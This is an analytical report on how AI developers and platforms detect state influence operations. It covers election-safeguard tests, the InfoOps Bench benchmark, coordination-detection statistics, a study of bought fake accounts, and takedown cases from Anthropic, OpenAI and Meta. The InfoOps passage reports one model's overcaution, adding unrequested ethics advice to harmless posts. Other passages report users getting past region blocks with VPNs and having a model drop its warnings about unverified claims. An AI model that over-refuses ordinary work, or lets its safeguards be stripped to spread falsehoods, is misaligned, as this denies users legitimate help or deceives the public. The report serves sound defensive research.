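Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports two such tests from April 2026. One used 600 prompts: 300 harmful ones, such as requests for election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or all but about one. In the other test, Anthropic simulated long conversations in which a user built up an influence operation step by step. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. The company doesn't say how many conversations it ran. If it ran 50, the two models would differ by only two conversations.

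Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign by themselves. With safeguards, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, the models Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half.

Anthropic has since released newer models, but what the tests cover matters more here than the scores. The influence-operation test covered fake personas, fabricated content and deceptive amplification, and the larger test counted ordinary campaign material as legitimate. If a government asked Claude for a truthful speech to give under its own name, writing it would probably count as a pass.

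*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from outside the big developers, comes closer to covering open persuasion. It uses claims from a system run by the researchers' company, pattrn.ai, that monitors Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources, including covert outlets, overt state media, and the accounts of officials and diplomats. The system collects about a million items a week and extracts specific allegations. One AI model rates how harmful each allegation would be if it were false and widely believed, and another checks whether it is true. The researchers sample 50 of the harmful allegations each week and score only those that the fact-checking model did not rate as true.

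They then asked 17 AI models to write content promoting each claim, using four prompts that did not mention where the claim came from or whether it was true. Another model judged the answers, and its main verdict agreed with human reviewers 92.3% of the time. A model's integrity score is the share of its answers that neither repeated the claim at full strength nor made it worse.

Scores ranged from 9.3% for Ministral 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral, to 91.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Model size did not explain the differences. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time, but softened the claim in 35.4% of its answers and kept it at full strength in 44.5%.

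High scores partly reflected a general reluctance to write about politics. When the researchers used 50 harmless facts instead, such as France's hosting of the 2024 Olympics, Haiku produced a satisfactory post only 70% of the time, compared with 95% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Haiku often failed because it added unrequested advice about journalistic ethics.

*InfoOps Bench* suggests that a rule about content can work against open state persuasion, since a model can decline to spread a harmful falsehood without knowing that an ambassador said it first. This is an exception to the claim that monitoring detects only concealment. But the researchers filtered out mild and accurate material, which makes up much of what many state outlets publish. That filter would have removed most of the largely accurate articles on the Pentagon-linked sites. A refusal also stops a particular post without showing the developer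 who wanted it.

### False alarms when the target is rare

Suppose a developer looked for state newsrooms directly, using a classifier that flags text friendly to a government. Because newsrooms are rare among the developer's users, finding them would be harder than the classifier's accuracy suggests.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000,000 drafting sessions come from state newsrooms. A classifier with 90% recall catches 180 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,800 sessions, it produces 9,998 false flags, and fewer than 2% of all its flags are correct. Now suppose that 200 of a different million sessions come from covert operators, and that the developer runs a detector for requests to create fake personas. Ordinary users seldom make similar requests, so this detector wrongly flags only 0.01% of other sessions.

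| Invented example | State-friendly text | Requests for fake personas |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions to find | 200 from state newsrooms | 200 from covert operators |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 0.01% |
| Correct flags | 180 | 180 |
| False flags | 9,998 | about 100 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.8% | 64% |

The persona detector is more useful to an investigator, because nearly two in three of its flags would lead to a covert operator. But it would find almost no open newsrooms, which have no more reason than other users to ask for fake personas. In the first million sessions, it would be expected to flag 0.02 of the newsrooms' 200 sessions. A developer with few investigators has a practical reason to look for deception, even if it has no view on whether open persuasion is acceptable.

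A 1% false alarm rate may also be optimistic. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) ran a propaganda classifier on propaganda and ordinary articles written by three AI models. It caught 99% of the propaganda by OpenAI's GPT-4o and by Mistral 3, and 77% of that by Llama 3.1. Among the ordinary articles, it wrongly flagged none of GPT-4o's, 14.4% of Llama's (80 out of 553) and 24.5% of Mistral's. The Llama articles it misjudged used slightly more rhetorical techniques than the others, 2.6 on average against 2.2. With a false alarm rate of 14.4%, the invented classifier would produce about 144,000 false flags, and only one flag in 800 would be right. These rates come from AI-written articles and may not hold for the mix of work that real users bring.

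Grouping sessions by account would help find people who regularly write state-friendly text, but the developer would still have to establish who employs them. If the 200 newsroom sessions came from ten accounts with 20 sessions each, every account would collect about 18 flags. Random errors would almost never give an ordinary user with 20 sessions even ten flags, but the classifier's errors wouldn't be random. A think-tank analyst who favours closer ties with Beijing, or a press officer in an allied government, would set it off repeatedly for the same reason as the newsroom.

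### Finding accounts that act together

Platforms can compare accounts with each other, as much academic work on influence operations does. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains that this method assumes genuine users normally behave with some individuality. Accounts that behave too much alike are therefore suspicious.

Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2025) provide a clear example of the method in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, which first appeared in a journal in 2022. They collected 11.3 million tweets by 1.2 million users from the month before the 2019 British general election. They listed the tweets each account had retweeted, giving less weight to popular ones, since many people share those without any plan. They then calculated how similar each pair of lists was and linked similar accounts in a network. They kept the strongest 1% of the links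 and treated every account still connected as coordinated. Many other studies also use an algorithm to divide the remaining network into clusters.

A filter that keeps the strongest 1% of links will always label some accounts as coordinated, even if nobody in the data planned anything together.

The useful signals also differ between platforms. Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, studied 793,000 videos from two months before the 2024 American presidential election. They found clusters that looked like campaigns by tracking which accounts posted at the same time and which used the same hashtags in the same order. Some clusters had near-identical videos and AI-generated voices. Similar speech, shared replies and shared use of TikTok's tools for building on someone else's video were poor signals, because ordinary TikTok users copy and remix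 each other all the time. TikTok had removed only a small fraction of the accounts they found suspicious. Without a confirmed list of fake accounts, it is hard to tell how much of this was due to TikTok's failure to act and how much to the method's mistakes.

When researchers do have such a list, they usually report an F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation) and is high only if both are. *Adaptive Causal Coordination Detection for Social Media* (2026) reports an F1 of 87.3% on data that include Twitter's records of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll factory. Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026), in *Beyond Content*, classified individual accounts instead of groups. They tried to pick out 99 of the agency's accounts among 12,064 Reddit users, using only the order in which people started threads, commented, replied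 or waited. Their best version scored 94.9%, against 91.2% for a method that read the text. With three actions per user, the behavioural method scored 91.4% and the text method 74.2%.

Each Reddit score is the average of an F1 for trolls and an F1 for ordinary users. Ordinary users were numerous and easy to classify correctly, so an average of 94.9% implies an F1 of roughly 90% for trolls. That is still high, but it comes from one organisation's activity between 2015 and 2018. Half of the trolls mostly started new threads, and nearly a third mostly commented directly under other people's threads. Few replied to anyone. An official news account also posts a lot and replies little, so such a detector could conceivably pick one out, but it would show only that the account broadcasts.

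### How much a cluster proves

Results are much weaker across many campaigns. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) examined 26 labelled operations using seven types of signal, such as shared links, hashtags and reposts. Its method beat 20 earlier ones, but its median F1 across all single signals was 0.40 at best. The best combination of signal and settings, based on reposts of the same post, reached 0.62. Even these scores overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers supplied the number of accounts to find.

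They also worked out when a group can be found at all. For two accounts that acted on the same item, they measure how close together in time the actions were and compare this with 100 random versions of the timing. This gives a p-value, the probability that chance would produce timing at least as close. They turn the p-value into a score, −log(p) − 1, which averages zero for accounts that act independently. A coordinated group then appears as a block of high scores in a large table of account pairs. If the table has n accounts, the group has k members and the average score inside the block is μ, fast methods can detect the block when μ is greater than the smaller of these two values:

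- √n / (k − 1)
- √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1))

Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 50 needs an average score of about 2.0 to be detected, which corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.05 for each pair. A group of 200 needs only about 0.36. Below a lower limit, about 0.47 for the group of 50, no method can detect the group reliably, however long it runs. Small, loosely synchronised groups can therefore be undetectable in principle, at least from one signal. Combining signals should help in theory, but it helped less in practice because members of the same operation used different signals.

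The answer also depends on what the researchers count as chance. In their loosest version, any closeness in time looks suspicious, and 84% of cases (each an operation seen through one signal) are within reach of fast methods. In their strictest version, which allows for many people reacting to the same viral post, only 36% are. The loosest versions still recovered the known operations best. Iannucci and colleagues suggest that the accounts in these data were not hiding in normal patterns of activity, possibly because the platform had caught the ones that were easy to catch.

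Their finding about clusters is more damaging to the usual approach. Under one model of chance, 36 cases were in theory beyond the reach of fast methods. A statistical test still found significant clustering in 35 of them, but the accounts it flagged matched the real operation better than chance in only 12. When the researchers pooled all seven signals, the operation's accounts typically made up between 4% and 22% of the cluster, depending on the model of chance. The rest were ordinary users who happened to act alike.

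A group that really is coordinated may still not be deceiving anyone. Cinelli and colleagues treat coordination, inauthenticity and harm as separate properties. Activists can coordinate openly, fans of a singer can do so harmlessly, and one person with one fake account can deceive without coordinating. They reported good progress in detecting coordination but "only limited results" in distinguishing authentic from inauthentic kinds. Newer work on the same British election data has the same gap. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) call the accounts coordinated but don't call them inauthentic, because the data cannot show whether they are genuine.

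Openly attributed accounts can be easy to detect and still not count as a violation. If twenty embassies of one country posted the same video within an hour, a coordination detector could well identify them correctly as acting together. But an analyst would see twenty official accounts and have nothing to report under a rule against false identities. The detector would miss a state broadcaster with one popular account, because there would be no partner accounts to compare it with.

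### A test with purchased fake accounts

Platforms also miss much of the inauthentic activity they do forbid. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) tested this in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a study for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga. In autumn 2025 they set up 28 inauthentic accounts on seven platforms, published 126 posts, and bought fake comments, likes, shares and views for these posts from commercial sellers. They identified 30,011 fake accounts this way, and checked five weeks after the purchase which still existed.

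| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte (Russia) | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the centre gives both) |

The centre's headline figure is that platforms removed 50.4% of the accounts on average, up from 13% in 2024. This is the unweighted average of the seven platforms' rates, and it would be about 43% without VKontakte, which removed 96%. VKontakte left most of the fake accounts' engagement in place even though it deleted nearly all of the accounts.

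User reports made little difference. When the researchers reported a sample of the surviving accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of them. TikTok removed the fake engagement on posts the centre showed it directly, but left similar engagement on the others.

The researchers used only non-political posts, and sellers of cheap engagement probably take less care to avoid detection than a state's own operators, so the results don't measure how well platforms catch state campaigns. But they show that a campaign staying online is weak evidence that it used no fake accounts.

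The purchased accounts were also used for other customers. Hundreds of the Facebook accounts followed pages that presented themselves as Chinese news sources. One of these pages carried Facebook's "China state-controlled media" label. The study can't show who paid for those followers, or whether anyone in the Chinese government knew about them.

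## What takedown and threat reports record

Detector tests use prepared data, so outsiders who want to know what companies catch among real users depend on the reports that AI developers and platforms publish about accounts they have banned or removed. These resemble case reports in medicine. A report of one patient's reaction to a drug proves that the reaction can happen and may explain how, but it doesn't show how common the reaction is. Likewise, one published ban of a state newsroom is enough to refute the claim that monitors never catch openly attributed persuasion, but a hundred published bans of fake personas would not show what share of state persuasion is openly attributed.

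Companies also choose their cases differently. Anthropic calls the cases in its September 2026 report the most notable and novel it found between December 2025 and August 2026, and warns that they are not typical. Meta says in its *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) that it aims to report comprehensively on the networks it removes for coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) but only samples other kinds of harm. Meta's list is therefore closer to a full count, but only of networks built on false identities.

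### The Breakout Scale

Anthropic and OpenAI grade most of their cases on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far an influence campaign has spread beyond its own accounts. Ben Nimmo, then an investigator at Graphika, published the scale through the Brookings Institution in 2020.

| Category | How far the material has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without reaching new communities |
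| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Into mainstream media |
| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It brings about a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

An operation's own figures are a poor measure of its influence, so investigators need another one. A Turkish company that sold election manipulation in Malaysia had a dashboard that counted the likes and views its fake accounts generated. Anthropic found that the dashboard showed millions for one senior official's account.

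The category depends on the route the material took, not on the size of its audience. One campaign in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten engagements, but OpenAI put it at the low end of Category Four because some regional news sites had published its articles. OpenAI put a pro-Russian operation in the same report in Category Three, although one of its posts got more than 150,000 views.

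The scale also fits open outlets poorly. When a state broadcaster shows a report on its own channel, the material never leaves the state's own accounts, so on a strict reading it has not broken out, even if a million people watch.

### Anthropic's nine cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report has nine influence cases.

| Who ran it | What they concealed | How Anthropic found it | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
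| A Russian speaker in the Central African Republic, linked to a successor of the Wagner Group | Russian control of a local radio station | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner | Four |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | The common owner of about 70 invented news sites | Continuing investigations | Two |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the Turkish company working on Malaysia | About 1,000 fake X accounts, and the state origin of republished articles | Internal detections | Two |
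| Four people supplying Russian state media | Their identities, and the common origin of stories that several outlets repeated | Internal detections | None given |
| Users at three Iranian state propaganda bodies | The state origin of messages, and the users' location | Internal investigations | Three |
| One person in Bangladesh supporting the Awami League, a party out of power | That the news was invented | Internal investigations | Three |
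| People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, the MEK | That an AI system was impersonating a real activist, and the group's part in "neutral" accounts | Internal investigations | Two |
| A Kenyan marketer | That one author wrote the "grassroots" posts | Tip from OpenAI | One |
| One person whom Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates | State funding of about 300 accounts, and authorship of UN testimony | Internal investigations | Three |

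Governments or state bodies were behind four of the nine operations, two of them Russian, one Iranian and one Emirati. The other five were commercial or partisan. All nine involved concealment, which is expected given how Anthropic defines an influence operation.

In several cases the same user also did work that a government could do in public. The Emirati user ghostwrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council and made sure that neither speech mentioned the UAE. A diplomat could have put the country's view of the war in Sudan to the Council under its own flag. (Anthropic's account is inconsistent on what happened next. Its summary of trends describes the testimony as delivered in a live session, while the case study says that the company can't confirm the testimonies reached their intended audiences.)

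The Iranian users were officials or worked for official bodies. One worked for the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which runs a network of cultural attachés abroad. He described the attachés' role as "not to be the narrator, but the director" of Iran's messages. An attaché's ordinary job is openly attributed persuasion, but this user planned to replace some of it with voices that appeared independent. Another user wrote statements in the voice of a spokesman for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from Iran's regular army. Anthropic treats this as impersonation. If the spokesman had asked for the text, it would have been speechwriting, and the request might have looked the same.

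### Four accounts in Russian newsrooms

The case of four people who supplied content to Russian state media is the strongest evidence against the claim that monitoring misses openly attributed state persuasion, because much of their work appeared under the outlets' own names. Anthropic found that they used Claude as a sub-editor in news operations that already had professional staff, and that this let one person produce far more than before.

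One user, the former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, gave Claude Romanian and Moldovan news, opinion polls and opposition posts, and got back articles in Russian. The articles appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency. Russian and Moldovan outlets then repeated the stories, so that each seemed to confirm the others. The user also spread invented, defamatory claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, ahead of the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025.

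Another user, the contractor with links to Russia, used Claude to turn material from Telegram channels into Latin American Spanish for Sputnik's Spanish service. A presenter and producer at Sputnik oversaw the work. The contractor also supplied material to A Toda Potencia, a supposedly independent Telegram channel that passes off Kremlin-aligned messages as local commentary.

The broadcast employee mentioned earlier based the captions and voiceover scripts on Russian newswires and on statements by the Defence Ministry and the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic confirmed that at least one of these items went on air. It doesn't describe the remaining user separately, but Sputnik Africa's X account posted a text identical to one Claude had written, so this user presumably worked for that service.

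Anthropic and the audiences each saw things the other could not. Viewers of RT and readers of Sputnik Africa's account knew which outlet they were following, but not that an AI model had drafted the words. Anthropic at first saw only a user trying to hide their identity, and had to connect the drafts to the outlets by finding published copies. Followers of A Toda Potencia were misled about where its commentary came from. Readers in Moldova could see that Sputnik and RIA Novosti had carried a story, but anyone who came across it in a third or fourth outlet would have had trouble tracing it back.

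The four accounts therefore count against the claim to different degrees. Anthropic says the editor and the contractor both took part in attribution laundering, so a search for deception could have detected their work. The broadcast employee's captions and the Sputnik Africa post are better counterexamples, since Anthropic describes no deception of the audience in either. In both cases, the user's identity was hidden from Anthropic.

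Anthropic could have named the rule that each of the four broke, as it did elsewhere in the same report. When it banned an account that profiled social media users in Iran and the Gulf, it cited its prohibitions on surveillance and coordinated inauthentic behavior. At least four rules could apply to the Russian newsrooms, and they have different implications.

- If the region limit was the reason, a state broadcaster in a supported country could do the same work and keep its account.
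- If Anthropic acted because the users disguised themselves, a newsroom that registered under its real name would be safe wherever Claude is available.
- A rule against laundering would cover the editor and the contractor but not the captions.
- A rule against false information would cover the claims about Sandu. It would also cover a user who, according to Anthropic, had Claude drop its warnings that some claims were unverified and present everything as confirmed. Accurate captions would not break it.

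The bans also came before November 2026, when Anthropic's new section on deceptive campaigns took effect, so the company was applying its older, scattered prohibitions.

The case disproves the strong version of the claim, that a developer can't notice drafting for an open outlet, because Anthropic noticed it four times. It doesn't show whether Anthropic would have acted against a newsroom that concealed nothing from the company, which is the situation the claim is about. Anthropic also doesn't report that the outlets published any less after the bans.

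### The reach of state outlets

Across its nine cases, Anthropic found that most of the content got little or no genuine engagement. The widest authentic reach came when state media outlets distributed the material on FM radio, satellite, shortwave and global television. If that holds generally, monitors are best at catching the operations that matter least.

The evidence behind the contrast is thin, though. The FM radio station is Radio Lengo Songo in the Central African Republic, which All Eyes on Wagner says the Wagner Group created and funded in 2017. A Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital, ran its daily output with Claude's help. The staff contracts that Claude drafted required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", and the user scored journalists' articles to decide whom to dismiss. The operators also got their material onto the national broadcaster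 by offering places on a Russian training programme for foreign journalists in return for airtime. Listeners heard what seemed to be a local station, so its reach was that of a covert outlet. The user also did some open work, drafting statements for spokespeople of the Russian House, Russia's official cultural centre in Bangui.

The only satellite and shortwave broadcasts in Anthropic's case studies belong to media run by the exiled Iranian opposition, which is not a state. The remaining broadcasts are RT's global television, for which Anthropic gives no audience figure. The only audience figure it gives in the state-media case is about 2,000 views of a Telegram post. Anthropic also can't tell what share of the outlets' output passed through Claude.

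An established broadcaster very probably reaches more people than a batch of new accounts. CyberScoop's report that the Pentagon's overt posts drew far more engagement than its covert network supports this. But Anthropic has inferred the difference from the type of channel and has not measured it. The state-media case has no Breakout category, possibly because the scale has no place for an audience that the state already has.

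### Nine operations in OpenAI's reports

Four OpenAI reports, published in February, June, August and October 2026, describe a total of nine influence operations. OpenAI calls all nine covert, but the operators varied widely in what they hid and how much of the work they gave to ChatGPT.

The February report has the widest range. Besides the campaign for Rudnev, it covers an account, probably Russian, that wrote articles on African politics for Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's research database. African news sites published his articles, which put the operation at the low end of Category Four, although its Facebook pages had few followers. Meta supplied the lead.

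Another user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without its help. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, and OpenAI found posts with few or no reactions. The user also described a much larger programme, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, that relied on Chinese AI models running on the operators' own computers, where no developer sees the prompts.

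In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills, a view many real Americans hold. Its operators linked to real news stories and seem to have worked for a private technology company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. The other group drew cartoons about US tariffs and told ChatGPT to show only President Trump and leave out China and its leader, Xi Jinping. OpenAI rated the activity Category One.

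Both campaigns support Gleicher's point about the content of deceptive networks. A Chinese diplomat could publish the tariff cartoons on an official account, and OpenAI's case against the operators was based on their hiding who they were.

The August report, on the International Burke Institute, describes a more elaborate disguise. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the institute's website attributed to experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, in some cases under the wrong author's name. An essay on migration was credited to an Australian professor of food science. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* adds that the institute listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it. Some accounts that posted the material carried the institute's name and logo, and others posed as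 ordinary readers. ChatGPT had written only the promotional posts, and OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Three.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, describes an operation in Latin America in which Russian operators used an invented woman, Mia Clark, to run a "Social Research Center" that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre's local staff seem to have been real people who did real research without knowing whom they worked for. The operators also forged documents and passed them off as leaks, and some of their false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, its first case at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans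 Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for a superior. In most cases OpenAI didn't see them use it to make campaign material, so the reports were its best evidence. A press office that openly works for a government also writes reports to its superiors, but those reports wouldn't contain evidence of a fake institute.

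The Iranian operation in the same report used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States in roughly a dozen publications, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators' own social media comments drew few reactions, so here too most of the reach came from an existing outlet's audience.

### Rybar, a branded channel

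The February operation that OpenAI named "Fish Food" is the closest case in these four reports to the Russian newsrooms in Anthropic's report. Its users wrote and translated material for Rybar, a Russian brand whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI found this material on Rybar's Telegram channel, its website and other accounts under its name. One user also made videos promoting Rybar.

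The operation served an openly branded channel, but that isn't quite the same as an openly attributed one. OpenAI doesn't describe Rybar as a state outlet. Subscribers know they are reading Rybar but may not know what connection, if any, it has to the Russian government.

OpenAI objected to more than the branded work. The main user also produced batches of English comments that appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared link to Rybar. Another request concerned a plan for covert interference in African politics. The plan included a proposal for what seemed to be an election team, and its most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. It's hard to say whether OpenAI would have banned an account that only translated signed posts for Rybar, though the access rules would have allowed a ban if the user was in Russia.

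The user got seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most successful got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. Since the tweets came from the same batch, the accounts probably explain the difference in views, which bears on how much AI adds to a channel that already has readers.

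### Have tactics moved into the open?

If monitors punish deception but not open persuasion, states have a reason to switch to open persuasion. The companies' reports show tactics changing, but mostly from one form of concealment to another.

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes changes in Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta first reported in 2022 and that used copies of real websites. By late 2024 it had become a stream of crude advertisements, most of which Meta's automated systems blocked before anyone saw them. The campaign stopped for more than a month in January 2026, then resumed in March with Hungary as a new target ahead of the country's election. Meanwhile, the organisations behind it started several smaller campaigns with more varied methods.

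One of these organisations is ANO Dialog, which the Moscow city government founded in 2019. It ran a network that tried to improve Americans' opinion of Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president. The operators placed flattering coverage on websites that publish for a fee, then paid to promote it on Meta's platforms. They also promoted genuine articles about him from Reuters and Politico, and surveyed Americans on whether they viewed him favourably.

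The advertisement promoted a real Reuters article by independent journalists, and Dmitriev is a real official. Only the identity of whoever paid for the advertisement was hidden, and Meta could remove the network because fake accounts had bought it. If the Russian government had bought the same advertisement from an official page, Meta's inauthentic behaviour policy would not have applied, although its separate advertising rules might have.

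A network run from France and Spain, probably by freelancers working for Russians, also relied on real people. It ran harmless patriotic advertisements to attract a genuine audience, then mixed politics into its posts. Its pages had about 184,200 followers. Together with the unwitting researchers in Latin America and the borrowed experts of the Burke Institute, this case suggests that some Russian operators now fabricate less and rely more on real people and audiences while hiding their own involvement. OpenAI compared its October cases to complex operations from before AI, so the methods are not new.

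None of this is a shift to openly attributed persuasion. The best evidence for such a shift is still DiResta's work on the Pentagon-linked websites, which covers one government and did not come from a company's takedowns.

Iran's record suggests that it added open persuasion to its covert operations more than it replaced them. Its embassies posted openly during the 2026 war, and in the same year Meta removed three networks that had hidden their Iranian origin. One posed as activists and nurses in African countries, another as Azerbaijani news outlets, and the third as American students and designers. The American personas ran 31 Instagram accounts, and about 79,400 accounts followed one or more of them. This could be what DiResta and Goldstein call a parallel campaign, in which open and hidden channels work at the same time, but Meta doesn't say whether the people behind the two were connected.

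### What a record of deception leaves out

A company that looks for deception will publish cases of deception, so we can't tell from its reports how much state persuasion is deceptive. A small invented example shows how badly this selection problem can distort both the estimated share and its trend.

Suppose a state runs 100 campaigns a year, 60 of them open and 40 hidden. Monitors catch half of the hidden ones. They catch 2% of the open ones, usually because someone broke an unrelated rule. Their reports will contain 20 hidden campaigns and about one open one, so open persuasion will seem to make up about 6% of the total when it makes up 60%.

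Now suppose the state moves half of its hidden campaigns into the open, so that 80 are open and 20 are hidden. The monitors, working as well as before, catch 10 hidden campaigns and one or two open ones. Published cases have fallen by nearly half, which an outsider could easily mistake for success, although the state is running as many campaigns as ever.

If there are *o* open campaigns and *h* hidden ones, and the chances of catching each kind are *p* and *q*, the open share of published cases is *op* / (*op* + *hq*). Readers see this share and sometimes a rough value for *o*, but never *p* or *q*, so they can't calculate the open share of all campaigns.

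Meta's evidence for its claim that behaviour-based detection remains effective against operations that use AI comes only from the networks it removed, which it identified through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis. That evidence excludes any network those methods missed and any campaign with no false identities to find. Meta also says that every network in its August report used generative AI in some identifiable form, but this may or may not be true of an embassy's press office.

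Counts by country need the same caution. Since it began reporting, Meta has removed 53 networks that originated in Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China. Much of China's effort to persuade foreigners goes through broadcasters and newspapers that carry their own names, as *Telling China's Story* documented, so the lower count doesn't mean that China tries less than Iran does. The counts also don't measure size, since the networks that Meta described in August ranged from 10 accounts and pages to 1,263.

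The developers' region limits also distort what the reports record. A press officer in Moscow who wants help with a signed statement must disguise his location, usually with a VPN. OpenAI mentions VPNs in its June, August and October cases. Disguising his location shows that he got around the block, but it's weak evidence that he meant to deceive readers. A press officer in a permitted country doesn't need to do this, so investigators have one less reason to look at him, even if he writes the same statement.

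The companies' reports are also less independent of one another than they look. Meta found the Burke Institute's pages after OpenAI shared information. OpenAI began its inquiry into the invented scholar with a lead from Meta, and it gave Anthropic the tip about Kenya. Sharing helps investigators, but it means one operation can appear in two reports, and a kind of activity none of the companies looks for is likely to be missing from all their reports.

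In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, calls on AI developers to publish threat reports as regularly as social media companies do. Regular reports would give researchers a better record of covert operations, which the October cases suggest can matter, but would not by themselves add openly attributed ones. To count those, someone has to list a state's embassies, broadcasters and officials and record everything they publish, whether or not it breaks a rule. The monitoring system behind *InfoOps Bench* already partly works this way.

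## Iran's embassy accounts and Lego videos in the 2026 war

When American and Israeli air strikes began on 28 February 2026, researchers already had a list of the X accounts belonging to Iran's embassies, consulates and senior officials, so they could count what those accounts posted before and after that date. No openly attributed campaign has been measured better. Two other pro-Iran efforts ran at the same time. A studio made AI-generated Lego-style videos and was slow to admit that the government was a customer, and accounts in two X networks posed as news outlets.

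### Jokes under an official name

Iran's embassies mostly posted formal diplomatic statements before the war, but many posted jokes after it began. When President Trump demanded that Iran open the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow sea route out of the Persian Gulf, the embassy in Zimbabwe replied, "We've lost the keys." The embassy in South Africa answered that the key was under the flowerpot, and the one in Bulgaria added a line about Jeffrey Epstein, the late financier and convicted sex offender. The most viewed embassy post, from Tajikistan, was an AI-generated video in which Jesus knocks Trump into a pit of fire. Trump had earlier shared a picture that seemed to show him as Jesus. Sikora and Bodnar (2026), in *Iran's diplomats launch a meme war*, call this style "shitposting", or low-effort, provocative posts meant to get a reaction.

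X sells the blue badge that once marked verified accounts, so a badge no longer proves that an account belongs to an embassy. *'Slopaganda'*, a fact-check by the European broadcasters at EBU Spotlight, confirmed that the accounts were genuine by comparing them with a list on the Iranian foreign ministry's website. Anyone who saw one of these posts on an embassy's account could see which government had posted it.

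Other people made much of the material the embassies posted. The embassy in South Africa posted a video by a German AI comedian called Snicklink, in which Trump sings "Blockade" to the tune of a 1980s pop song. The post got 8.8 million views. Snicklink replied with a new clip in which Trump says, "You people are not supposed to publish my video." The embassy in Tajikistan shared a video of Epstein taking over Trump's body, made by an account that sells merchandise with the same artwork. EBU Spotlight checked this video with SynthID, Google's detector for the invisible watermarks its AI tools leave, and found them throughout.

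Because the embassy only reposted the video, Google would have seen at most an artist making grotesque political satire. This is the opposite of the case where an unpaid influencer reposts a ministry's video.

The accounts also coordinated openly. ASL19, a group that works on internet freedom in Iran, describes in *Inside the Influence Network of Iran's Diplomatic Missions on X* how missions in Britain, Pakistan, Thailand and elsewhere reposted and tagged each other and built on each other's jokes. It could not establish who directs the accounts or whether people in the host countries help run them. Open coordination does not break rules against false identities, and neither ASL19 nor Sikora and Bodnar report that X removed or restricted any of the accounts.

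Britain did object to one embassy message. On 28 April, it summoned Iran's ambassador over a Telegram post in which the London embassy invited Iranians in the UK to register their support for the Islamic Republic and its Supreme Leader. The Foreign Office called the post "completely unacceptable" and said that messages which might encourage violence must stop. Its complaint was about the post's content, and it made that complaint through an ordinary diplomatic protest rather than a platform's rules.

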